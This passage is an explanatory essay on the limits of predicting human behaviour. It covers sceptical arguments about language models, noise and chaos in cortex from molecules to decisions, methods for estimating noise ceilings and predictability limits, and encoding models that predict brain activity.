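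Children show how much bias can help with learning. They learn to talk and behave like the people around them from a few years of experience, with brains that evolution has adapted for it. This doesn't show that engineers will find a bias that works as well, and Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one. He concludes only that nobody has proved human-like behaviour unlearnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either.

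### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the limit they appeal to. A sceptic may hold that:

- no computer could produce human-level language;
- a computer could, but it would take too long;
- a fast program exists, but a language model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data;
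- a language model couldn't represent the program at all;
- producing language isn't computation in the first place.

He treats van Rooij and colleagues' argument as the standard example of an argument about learning, and finds that many others are also about learning once stated precisely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level language requires a model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. But a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the disagreement is over whether it can learn a world model from text. The answer may depend on the network and the text, so the question is poorly suited to a general proof of impossibility.

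Guerzhoy also argues from evolution against some sceptics. If people are physical systems and P ≠ NP, he says, anyone who thinks a physical process can't feasibly produce human-level language must believe that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that. But as his own point about SAT suggests, evolution only had to produce some creatures that could talk. It didn't need a method that would work on every case of an NP-hard problem, so the existence of people gives no reason to doubt that P ≠ NP. Their existence does show that one case was solvable, though by a process that ran for billions of years and didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

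### Heavy tails and infinite averages

Another argument, which circulates online, is that learning must fail because some human choices have heavy-tailed outcomes. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A few start-up companies, for example, may earn more than all the others together. When the tail is heavy enough, the distribution has no finite average. According to the argument, the distribution's entropy is then undefined as well, so a model trained to reduce its average surprise has nothing to converge on.

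The step from the average to the entropy is wrong. Suppose the possible outcomes are the whole numbers x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities

$$p(x) = \frac{x^{-(1+a)}}{Z}$$

where a is greater than 0 and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average outcome and the entropy are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x} x^{-a} \qquad\quad H = \log_2 Z + \frac{1+a}{Z}\sum_{x} \frac{\log_2 x}{x^{1+a}}$$

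The first sum is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. The second is finite for every a above 0, because the logarithm grows more slowly than any power of x. When a is exactly 1, the average is infinite but the entropy is about 2.36 bits, less than the 2.58 bits of a fair die. Unlike the average, the entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, not on how large they are.

If a were 0, the probabilities would add up to infinity, so there would be no distribution. Some distributions do have infinite entropy, but they have even heavier tails than these. Text of limited length can't have infinite entropy. A text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of at most about 15,600 bits, however people choose their words. Infinite averages are a serious problem for anyone estimating the average return on start-ups, but they don't prevent a model from learning which word is likely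 to come next.

### Behaviour that really is unlearnable

Finite entropy doesn't guarantee that a learner will succeed. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random letters as long as the message. She shifts each letter of her message by the corresponding letter of the pad and never uses the pad again. To anyone without the pad, each letter she sends is equally likely to be any of the 26, so no model has more than a 1 in 26 chance of guessing it, even after seeing a million of her earlier messages.

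But the distribution of her letters is easy to learn, since each one appears equally often. A machine with its own pad could encrypt messages as well as she does. Nobody can learn which letter she will send next, though, because that depends on something missing from the data.

Ciphers with short keys are closer to the kind of example van Rooij and colleagues need. A short program produces the cipher's output, but someone without the key may have no practical way to find that program. If ordinary conversation and reasoning depended on rules that were as hard to find, their conclusion might be right even though their proof fails.

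Nobody has shown that complexity and randomness make human behaviour impossible to learn from data. People follow many rules that they also teach and write down, and models already predict people's choices in experiments much better than chance. But people also have private memories and plans that leave no trace in the data. How much knowing these would improve predictions depends on how much of the variation that models don't yet predict comes from noise in the brain itself.

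## Noise and chaos in the brain

Neurons communicate with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A neuron fires a spike when the voltage across its outer membrane rises past a threshold. The spike runs along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Each of these stages is partly random, and the randomness starts with single molecules.

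### Random events in single cells

A neuron's voltage changes when charged atoms flow through ion channels, which are proteins that form pores in its membrane. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (O'Donnell and van Rossum, 2014) explains that heat makes a channel switch between open and closed, and that each switch takes less than a millionth of a second. The voltage affects how likely a channel is to open but doesn't determine when it will. *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* (Braun, 2021) reports that researchers have looked for patterns in when single channels open and close, including the kind a chaotic process would leave, and have found none.

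A forecaster could hardly remove this noise by watching the molecules more closely. AI Impacts argues that anyone who could follow the thermal motion of single atoms could also sort the fast ones from the slow ones, and so heat one container of gas and cool another without doing any work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this.

Much of the randomness averages out, though. If each of N channels has a probability p of being open, independently of the others, then Np are open at any moment, give or take √(Np(1 − p)). When p is one half, the number of open channels varies by about 10% of its average in a group of 100, but by only about 1% in a group of 10,000. Channel noise matters most in thin fibres, because they have few channels, and in cells already close to firing. O'Donnell and van Rossum cite measurements in cultured neurons where the voltage typically fluctuated by less than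 0.3 millivolts, but also an experiment in which a few channels opening by chance set off a spike.

Synapses are noisier. A spike arriving at a synapse should trigger the release of a packet of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell, but often nothing is released. In one well-studied connection, between large neurons in the fifth of the cortex's six layers, the probability of release is about 50% in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish and an estimated 10% in the living brain (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*). Synapses also release packets spontaneously, without a spike. Few molecules take part in each release, so their random behavior averages out very little. If two neurons share five synapses, and each works 10% of the time independently of the others, 59% of spikes fail to cross any of them (0.9⁵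 ≈ 0.59).

### Running the same piece of cortex twice

Nolte and colleagues repeatedly restarted a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex from the same state, which is impossible with a living brain. The model has 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 36 million synapses. They set its noise to match laboratory measurements. Every synapse could fail to release neurotransmitter or release it spontaneously, 1,137 neurons of irregularly firing types had ion channels that opened and closed at random, and every neuron received a slightly noisy current. They saved 40 complete states of the running model and restarted it twice from each, with different random numbers each time.

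The membrane voltages in the two runs reached more than half of their eventual difference within 20 milliseconds. The two runs remained slightly more alike than runs that had never shared a state, but only for about 400 milliseconds.

To find the cause, the researchers switched the sources of noise on and off. Synaptic noise alone made the runs diverge about as quickly as all the sources together, while ion-channel noise or the noisy current alone took much longer. They estimate that any noise source missing from the model would have to change a neuron's voltage by about a millivolt to matter more than synaptic noise.

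They then removed the randomness by giving both runs the same random numbers, and added one extra spike to one neuron in one run. The runs still drifted apart, though more slowly, and ended up almost as different as before. The same happened when they gave every neuron a pulse of current so weak that most of the spikes it shifted moved by less than a twentieth of a millisecond. So the model is chaotic even without noise. When they kept the noise but stopped changes from spreading between neurons, the voltages varied less than in the full network. Synaptic noise keeps creating small differences, which the network amplifies.

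The number of spikes was much steadier than their timing. Spike counts are usually compared with a Poisson process, in which spikes come at random moments and the variance of the count equals its average. For most of the model's neurons, the count varied far less than this from one second-long run to another. Someone who no longer knew the model's exact state could still have estimated fairly well how often each neuron would fire.

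Nolte and colleagues also gave the model sensory input. They used spikes recorded from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, while experimenters moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats. Across 30 runs with the same input but different noise, some neurons fired at the same times to within milliseconds. The thalamic input was weak and made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4, and even fewer in the deeper layers. When the researchers stopped the cortical neurons from passing the response on to one another, most responded much less reliably. The connections that amplify noise without a stimulus therefore also help the network respond reliably to one.

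This model simulates a two-week-old rat's cortex and leaves out some sources of noise, such as channels that open and close at random in long nerve fibres. The researchers also gave it the same input every time, so its reliability is an upper bound. But *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) found similar precision in living mice. As the mice felt objects with their whiskers, over 70% of the spikes recorded from layer 4 neurons came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as possible for a count that must be a whole number.

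### Disturbing a living brain

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, inferred that living cortex must be very noisy because it is so sensitive to small disturbances. If extra spikes easily lead to others, then spikes that appear or go missing by chance must keep disturbing the timing of other spikes. London and colleagues concluded that the brain can compute reliably in only two ways. It can use a rate code, in which the information is in how often neurons fire and not in exactly when, or it can produce very large, fast jumps in voltage that stand out from the noise. Such jumps were very rare in their recordings, so they think the cortex mainly uses a rate code.

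Nolte and colleagues don't contradict this, because they claim only that the cortex can time spikes precisely, not that it generally relies on precise timing. If London and colleagues are right, unpredictable spike times are less of a problem for predicting behaviour than they first appear, because whatever the brain does with a rate code can't depend on the exact times.

Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice while recording 100 to 300 neighbouring cells. They stimulated 54 neurons, 100 to 150 times each. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more than before, and fewer than 1% fired less. Neurons of this kind connect directly to only about 5–8% of the similar cells nearby, so much of the effect probably passed through other cells.

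About 60% of the time, a program could identify from the neighbours' activity which of up to ten neurons the researchers had stimulated, compared with 10–25% for guessing. Its accuracy dropped quickly once the stimulation ended. Doubling the number of added spikes raised the neighbours' response by only about a fifth. The neighbours fired more, but their variability relative to their average firing didn't change.

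Ribeiro and colleagues got similar results from a simulated network close to a critical point, where each spike leads on average to about one more. Well below that point a disturbance soon dies out, and above it activity can keep itself going. Their experiment shows that a single neuron's spikes can spread through living cortex. It can't show whether an extra spike permanently changes the exact pattern of later spikes, because each trial started from a different state and the researchers had to average over many trials. The simulation remains the better evidence on that question.

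### How long a precise measurement stays useful

The AI Impacts review collects measurements of the Lyapunov time, here the time it takes an error to double (one bit), in parts of the nervous system. It was about 5 to 10 milliseconds in the inferior olive, a structure at the base of the brain, in guinea pigs, and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the human brain during an epileptic seizure.

Suppose an observer knows the state of such a system to one part in a billion. That is about 30 bits of precision, because thirty doublings multiply an error by roughly a billion. At 10 milliseconds per bit she can follow the system for

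$$30 \text{ bits} \times 10 \text{ ms per bit} = 300 \text{ ms} = 0.3 \text{ seconds}$$

As with the logistic map, better measurement adds little. Measuring a billion times more precisely would extend her forecast by only 0.3 seconds. If errors grew at the rate measured during seizures, her original precision would allow a forecast of 9 to 15 seconds.

Even these figures hold only if no new noise enters after the measurement. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, the two runs started from identical states, and synaptic noise still made them diverge within tens of milliseconds, so even a perfect measurement of the starting state would have allowed accurate prediction only briefly.

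It isn't clear that either Lyapunov time applies to a healthy human brain as a whole. Researchers usually study the whole brain with EEG, in which each electrode on the head picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. According to AI Impacts, some studies of normal EEG recordings report signs of chaos, while others show that certain kinds of noise can produce the same signs. Seizures are clearly chaotic but much simpler than normal activity.

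The review concludes that brains can switch quickly between chaotic and non-chaotic activity. One of its examples is how the retinas of salamanders and people respond to a flashing light. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the animal smells an odor it has learned. So the same brain might be much more predictable at some moments than at others.

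### Variability with hidden causes

Neuroscientists can't measure everything that reaches a neuron, so some of what they record as noise may have a cause they missed. Nolte and colleagues found a hint of this in their model. Its spike counts varied less than a Poisson process, whereas counts in living animals often vary about as much as one. The researchers infer that the extra variability in living animals comes from other parts of the brain.

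Some of the apparent noise reflects what the animal is doing. In 2019 neuroscientists published recordings of more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice, made in the dark while a camera filmed the animals' faces. The neurons stayed active with nothing to see, and the largest single pattern in their activity followed the mouse's running speed and pupil size. A summary of the mouse's facial movements in 16 numbers predicted about 45% of the variation that the researchers counted as explainable, or less than 45% of the total. Without the camera, they could easily have mistaken this variation for noise.

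Later work with the face-tracking program *Facemap* also uses movement to explain neural activity. It cites earlier findings that different neurons follow different mixtures of whisking, sniffing and grooming, and that these movement signals continue while a mouse looks at something or makes a decision.

These results are consistent with the noise at synapses. According to *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics*, which reanalyses the 2019 recordings, the researchers sampled the neurons' activity only three times a second. That is enough to show slow changes in how active a neuron is, but much too slow to show when each spike occurred. A mouse's movements could explain much of the slow changes while chance at the synapses still governed the timing of each spike.

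The finding may not carry over to people either. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that movement had little effect on visual cortex in macaque monkeys. Other hidden causes may matter more in primates, but researchers would have to identify them before a forecaster could use them.

Variability also tends to fall when an animal sees something. *Stimulus onset quenches neural variability* (2010) reports this drop in all 14 sets of recordings it examined, from seven areas of the cortex in monkeys and cats. The drop occurred in awake and anaesthetised animals, even when the stimulus hardly changed the average firing rate. *The Magnitude of Trial-By-Trial Neural Variability Is Reproducible over Time* finds a similar drop in human EEG recordings from two sessions a year apart. But in *Size tuning of neural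 response variability in laminar circuits*, very small images made a substantial fraction of neurons in macaque visual cortex more variable.

If the variability came only from a fixed amount of randomness in each cell, it would be hard to see why an image should reduce it without changing how much the cell fires. Some of it probably comes from the state of the whole network, which the image changes. But the drop doesn't reveal what kind of network it is, because very different models reproduce it:

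- *Where’s the Noise* gets noise-like activity, and the drop, from a fully deterministic network.
- Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, get the drop from a stable network, in which disturbances die away.
- Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026), in *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, start from three equations that behave chaotically and add feedback of a kind found in the cortex. The feedback turns the chaos into regular cycles, and the model also shows the drop.

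Borjkhani and colleagues' model is deliberately crude and represents all the excitatory neurons with a single number. But if this stable model is right about visual cortex, small disturbances may fade there instead of growing, and Nolte and colleagues' result may not hold. Experimenters have measured noise at synapses directly, so the case for it doesn't depend on that dispute.

### Quantum proposals

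Two claims about quantum physics come up here. The first is that quantum events in the brain supply randomness, which chaos then amplifies. Some biological processes do use quantum effects, and AI Impacts describes evidence that some birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons in the eye. But it knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain, and Braun argues that heat is enough to explain the randomness of ion channels. Even a quantum source would make little difference, because a program can imitate chance by drawing random numbers with the right probabilities. The second claim, from the physicist Roger Penrose, is that human thought includes steps that no computation can carry out. If so, no program could think as people do, even with random numbers. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff look for the physical basis of such thought in microtubules, tiny tubes inside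 cells, but AI Impacts describes this as a minority view among neuroscientists and molecular biologists. Evidence that the brain is noisy doesn't support Penrose's claim, because a noisy process can be computable apart from its random numbers.

### Whether decisions inherit the noise

One neuron can sometimes affect what an animal does. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex made a whisker move. Stimulating one in the area that processes touch from the whiskers had a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. So random spikes might occasionally tip a decision, although stimulating a neuron on purpose may have a larger effect than one extra random spike.

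Braun makes a stronger claim, arguing that the brain stays close to thresholds at every level, from ion channels to thought, so that small random events keep determining what it does next. He considers this flexibility a precondition of free choice. His best example is an organ sharks use to detect electric fields. The voltage in its cells oscillates regularly, peaking near the threshold, and noise determines whether each peak triggers a spike. This is good evidence that noise can matter in a sensory cell, but he has no comparable evidence for decisions.

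Molecular noise can affect behaviour only if every level in between amplifies it. If any level averages the noise away, chaos at higher levels can only amplify differences that come from elsewhere, such as the person's surroundings. Computers have such a level, because a bit stays at 0 or 1 despite the random motion of the atoms in the chip. AI Impacts thinks the brain does not, and that in at least some important part of the brain, under some conditions, every level probably amplifies the noise, though it admits that this is hard to show.

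The effect of noise also depends on how close the decision is. Suppose that 10,000 neurons in a woman's brain favour tea and another 10,000 favour coffee, and that she picks the drink whose group fires more spikes. Each neuron fires about five spikes while she decides, with the variability of a Poisson process, so each group fires about 50,000 spikes, give or take about 220. If the two groups are equally active on average, noise alone determines her choice. If the tea group is 1% more active on average, she picks tea about 94% of the time, and if it is 5% more active, she practically always does. In the 5% case, an observer could confidently predict her choice without being able to predict when any one neuron would fire.

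In the example, the neurons vary independently, but in real brains their activity often rises and falls together. Averaging then removes less of the variability, and even decisions that aren't especially close may be uncertain. But shared variability is also the most likely to have a hidden cause, like the running mouse's speed.

Noise and chaos therefore tightly limit how far ahead individual spikes can be predicted, probably to well under a second in a network like Nolte and colleagues' when no stimulus drives it. They do not impose a similar general limit on predicting a person's choices. Researchers would have to measure people's behaviour to find out how often they face choices as evenly balanced as the one between tea and coffee.

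## How the limit on predicting behaviour is measured

The simplest way to find out how predictable someone's choices are is to ask her the same question twice and see whether the answers agree. Suppose there are two possible answers, she gives her more usual one with probability p each time, and her first answer doesn't affect her second. Her answers agree if she gives the usual one both times or the unusual one both times, so the agreement rate is

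$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An observer who always guesses her usual answer is right with probability p, and nobody who knows only the question can do better. Solving for p therefore gives the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach:

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If she agrees with herself 68% of the time, a model can predict at most 80% of her answers. A model that predicted 76% might look mediocre, but it would be only four points below the limit. The tea drinker's numbers are the same. Her drinks on two random mornings match 68% of the time, and the best guess is right on 80% of mornings.

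The formula fails if a person's answers affect each other. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will agree with herself too often, and the estimated ceiling will be too high.

The formula also overestimates the ceiling when a researcher pools easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions have a ceiling of 95% and the other half a ceiling of 65%. A respondent asked each question twice gives the same answer 90.5% of the time on the easy half and 54.5% on the hard half, which averages 72.5%. Putting 72.5% into the formula gives a ceiling of 83.5%, but the true average is 80%. Pooling questions with different ceilings always produces an overestimate, because each extra point of agreement raises the ceiling by less than the one before. The researcher could instead calculate a ceiling for each question, but she would need many repeats of each, because two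 answers to a question can only give an agreement rate of 100% or 0%.

### Using a model to estimate the ceiling

When researchers can't repeat every question many times, they can train a very flexible model on a large set of choices and treat its score as an estimate of the limit. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, the same data other researchers had used for Centaur, a much larger model. They then tested the models on people whose choices they had left out of the training data.

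The eight models compared most closely had almost the same average surprise, between 0.509 and 0.537 nats per choice (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That corresponds to giving the option a person chose a probability of about 60%. Training on human choices lowered the surprise by 0.188 nats on average, whereas making one of the models 23 times larger lowered it by only 0.019.

When models of very different sizes stop at nearly the same score, they may have reached the ceiling, or they may all have missed the same structure in the data. Oh and Gobet accept that their training method might miss some of it. But on eighteen experiments of kinds the models had not seen, scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats, and larger models did clearly better. They therefore trust such an estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Even for those, a model's score on new choices shows only that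 the ceiling is at least that high, since a better model might still be found.

The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues use the ceiling to judge theories. Their measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a theory achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each E is a prediction error, and E_best is the lowest error anyone could reach with the same information. If many people have faced the same problems, a researcher can estimate E_best with a lookup table that predicts, for each problem, what people most often did. Suppose that coin-toss guesses are wrong 50% of the time, a theory is wrong 26% of the time, and the best possible predictions are wrong 20% of the time. The theory achieves 24 of the 30 possible percentage points of improvement, so it is 80% complete, and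 even a 100% complete theory would be wrong 20% of the time.

A theory's completeness can fall even if the theory doesn't change. If researchers recorded something new about each person that made it possible to cut the error to 10%, the same theory would achieve 24 of the 40 possible points of error reduction, making it 60% complete.

### From entropy to accuracy

Nobody can make a person live the same Tuesday twice, so researchers who study daily life need another method. They can estimate the entropy of a person's behaviour from a long record, and then use Fano's inequality to convert it into a limit on accuracy. If the person has N options and the entropy is S bits, the highest possible accuracy, Π, satisfies

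$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

H(Π) is the entropy of a two-way outcome, in which the guess is right with probability Π and wrong with probability 1 − Π. The other term covers wrong guesses, when the correct answer could be any of the remaining N − 1 options.

Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, applied this to three months of a mobile phone company's billing records. The records showed the nearest tower each time a customer used the phone, which gave the customer's location to within about three square kilometres. They selected 50,000 people who used their phones often and asked how well anyone could predict a person's tower in each hour.

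If a typical user had moved at random among her usual towers, each hour would have brought about 6 bits of surprise, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. The estimated entropy was only 0.8 bits, which is equivalent to fewer than two places. With 64 places, an accuracy of 93% gives

$$0.37 + 0.07 \times 5.98 \approx 0.79 \text{ bits}$$

so 0.8 bits allows an accuracy of about 93%. The limit was close to 93% for most people, including those who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres. Much of it depended on the order in which they visited places. When the researchers used only how often each person visited each place, the typical limit dropped to about 30%.

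The 93% figure is an upper limit on a forecaster's accuracy. Song and colleagues didn't build a model that reached it, but they tested a simple rule that guesses the place a person visits most often at that hour of the week. The rule was right about 70% of the time on average and about 90% at night. People are easy to predict hour by hour because they often don't move. According to *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018), this is the main reason for limits above 90%. A forecaster could therefore be right nearly all the time about where people are but still be poor at predicting where they go next.

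The estimate of 0.8 bits is uncertain. For a typical user, the researchers had no location for about 70% of the hours, so they estimated what the entropy would have been with complete data. They checked this estimation method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour. To calculate entropy, they used a method from file compression that gives repetitive sequences low entropy. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) explains that this method needs very long records to reach the right answer. On shorter records, it usually overestimates the entropy and so sets the limit on prediction accuracy too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) reports that, on records covering long periods, neural networks clearly exceeded the calculated limit. No model can exceed a real limit, so the calculation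 must have been wrong for those records.

Fano's inequality can also give a limit that is too high. Suppose the tea drinker's café adds cocoa to its menu, and she never orders it. Her entropy is still 0.72 bits, and the best guess is still right 80% of the time. But with N = 3, the formula gives a limit of 86%, because that accuracy would be possible at the same entropy if her other choices were split evenly between coffee and cocoa. The limit is exact for two options but usually too high for more.

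### Ceilings that are too low or too high

Researchers who study brain recordings and emotions have recently found similar problems with their own ceilings. Neuroscientists score a model of brain activity by how closely its predictions correlate with the recordings. To find the highest correlation any model could reach, they show people the same pictures or film several times. If the response to the pictures has variance σ_s² and the noise has variance σ_η², the ceiling for the average of n recordings is

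$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

When the signal and noise variances are equal, the ceiling on a model's correlation with the data is 0.71 for a single recording and 0.95 for the average of ten, because averaging removes most of the noise.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed the common methods of estimating this ceiling mathematically and tested them on simulated recordings whose true ceiling was known. The methods work reasonably well if the brain responds in the same way every time. But if the recordings come from different people, or the electrodes have moved between sessions, most of the methods treat real differences in response as noise and set the ceiling too low. One method tries to avoid this by learning to predict each recording from the others, and then estimating how well it would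 do with an unlimited number of recordings. Its ceiling also tends to be too low, because it assumes that extra recordings soon stop helping and ignores the errors that come from learning from limited data. The researchers think this may explain why models often score above it. Noise that several recordings share pushes the ceiling too high, because all the methods count it as a response to the pictures.

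When the brain's response differs from one recording to the next, the available methods can give only a minimum for the ceiling, so Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance as a range. If a model scores 0.3 and the ceiling is at least 0.5, the model has reached between 30% and 60% of the ceiling.

In research on emotions, the ceiling on prediction comes from disagreement between people. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied about 58,000 online comments, each labelled for emotion by three or four people. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a standard program disagreed with a randomly chosen person's label about 39% of the time. Inoshita's estimates of how much of this error no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how he estimated the ceiling. The 103% figure would mean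 that the program made fewer errors than the minimum possible, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the ceiling is wrong. The only claim that held up under all his checks was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

The estimates vary so much partly because three labels are weak evidence of how people in general would read a comment. Suppose that 80% of people would call a comment joyful and 20% would call it surprised. Three people would all choose the same label 52% of the time, and a researcher who saw only their labels would think everyone agreed. Careless labelling has the opposite effect, making a clear comment look ambiguous.

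### What was measured

Every measured limit depends on what the researchers recorded. Inoshita defines his limit for a particular group of people, set of instructions, context and list of labels, and he notes that a model with information from outside the text could beat it. Song and colleagues point out that people's movements can easily look random to someone who doesn't know their motives or schedules. A forecaster with access to people's calendars would face a different limit from one with only their phone records.

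Information theory makes the same point in general. If Y is what a person does, X is what the researchers already know and Z is something new, then

$$H(Y \mid X, Z) \le H(Y \mid X)$$

On average, learning Z can lower the remaining entropy but can't raise it. For the tea drinker, Z might be how well she slept.

A low ceiling therefore doesn't show that people are intrinsically random. Researchers need separate evidence about where the variation comes from to show that some of it would remain no matter what they recorded.

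### Where errors enter a decision

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, looked for the source of people's errors in a guessing game. Participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three a second, and had to guess which of two or three imaginary decks these "cards" came from. Each deck favoured certain tilts of the stripes, but the decks overlapped so much that one card was weak evidence. The best strategy was to add up the evidence from all the cards, and people did noticeably worse than a program that did this perfectly.

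People could have made errors in judging the tilts (sensing), in weighing or adding up the evidence (inference), or in choosing a deck that didn't match their own conclusion (selection). Selection happens once per game, so selection errors should add the same variability however many cards there are. But the variability in people's choices grew steadily with the number of cards, as it would if people made errors on each card.

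Errors in sensing could also build up in this way, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the results alone. People would have to be barely able to distinguish tilts about 20 degrees apart, but when asked about only the last card, participants could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart. In a model with all three sources of error, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

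The review *Noise in Cognition* notes that errors in inference could come from deterministic calculations instead of noise. For example, someone who always gave too much weight to the latest cards would make mistakes that weren't random. To tell the two apart, Drugowitsch and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they repeated the same sequences of cards without telling the participants. A person with a fixed but mistaken rule would give the same wrong answer each time. About a third of the shortfall came from consistent biases, including too much weight on recent cards. The other two thirds came from answers that varied with no pattern the researchers could find, and this variation made people lose about 30% of the information in each card.

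The researchers conclude that imprecise inference limits how well anyone can predict human choices under uncertainty. Their results are good evidence of a limit for an observer who knows only the cards and the person's past answers. The researchers checked for lapses of attention and slowly changing biases, and neither explained the result. But if something unrecorded in the person's brain changed between two showings of the same sequence, they would have counted its effect as random. The game also gave people weak evidence at high speed. Many everyday decisions are much less finely balanced, so the same imprecision would change fewer of them.

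In an earlier paper, *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued that scientists blame too much of the variability in behaviour on noise. They suggest that in complex tasks, most of this variability probably comes from the brain's use of simplified and partly wrong models of the world. In one example, a politician has a steady approval rating of 60% and pays for two polls a week, one of 900 people and one of 100. He doesn't know the sizes, so he gives the two results equal weight. His weekly estimate typically varies by about 2.6 points, but weighting the polls by size would reduce this to about 1.5. The extra variation looks like noise, but his calculation involves no chance, so anyone who saw both polls and knew his rule could predict his estimate exactly.

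A wrong model can also make behaviour hard to predict. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that estimated the tilt of stripes in a slightly noisy image. One was built for stripes of the wrong width, and its output varied 54 times as much as the other's. Without noise in the image, neither output would have varied. If the noise came from the eye, a forecaster who knew everything about the faulty detector still couldn't predict its output, because the detector would be magnifying noise she couldn't see.

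A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same cards, so the repeated card sequences are evidence against fixed rules explaining most of the errors in that game, though not against rules that magnify noise. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing separately for a wrong strategy and for imprecise execution, because a person can have one without the other.

### Trying to be random

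People also find it hard to be unpredictable on purpose. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, each built a machine at Bell Labs that played a game against people by guessing which of two options they would choose. A player who chose at random would have lost only half the time in the long run, but the machines beat most people.

Shannon's machine needed very little memory because it tracked only eight situations, defined by whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had switched options in between. If he had reacted to a situation the same way the last two times, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. People lost to it because they had habits, such as switching after a loss, that they didn't notice or couldn't suppress.

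These habits can change with practice. In 1986 the psychologist Allen Neuringer asked people to produce random sequences on a computer using two digits. At first, statistical tests easily distinguished their sequences from a computer's random ones. He then showed them their test scores after each attempt, and with enough practice they learned to produce sequences that passed. Their sequences may still have had patterns that his tests didn't cover. But the training made them harder to predict, so a ceiling measured beforehand would have been too high afterwards.

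## How well models predict and copy brain activity

Some researchers model brains to predict the activity that a picture, film or story will produce. They fit their models to brain recordings from people or animals who saw or heard it. Others want to emulate a brain in software, based on its wiring. Researchers have made far more progress on prediction, but emulation is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith say is impossible.

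### Predicting the response to a film

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus. Researchers typically build and test one like this:

1. They show people or animals many pictures or films and record their brain activity.
2. They run the same material through an artificial neural network, which turns each moment of it into a long list of numbers called features. One feature might track vertical edges and another might track faces.
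3. For each neuron or small patch of brain, they find the weighted sum of features that best matches the recording.
4. They use those weights to predict the response to new material.
5. They calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings, and divide it by the noise ceiling.

If the correlation is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.5, the normalised score is 0.8. The square of that score, 64%, is the share of the explainable variation that the model predicts.

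Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modelled the visual cortex of mice. They recorded neural activity while awake mice watched natural videos, using calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. They trained a network to learn useful features from more than 900 minutes of these recordings, which covered about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The model also takes in the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size. In tests on single mice, leaving out running speed and pupil size lowered accuracy by only 2.8%.

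The researchers then kept the trained network fixed and fitted only the rest of the model to four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each mouse, the median score across neurons passed 0.65 in all four. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach that score. A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for only about 42% of the explainable variation.

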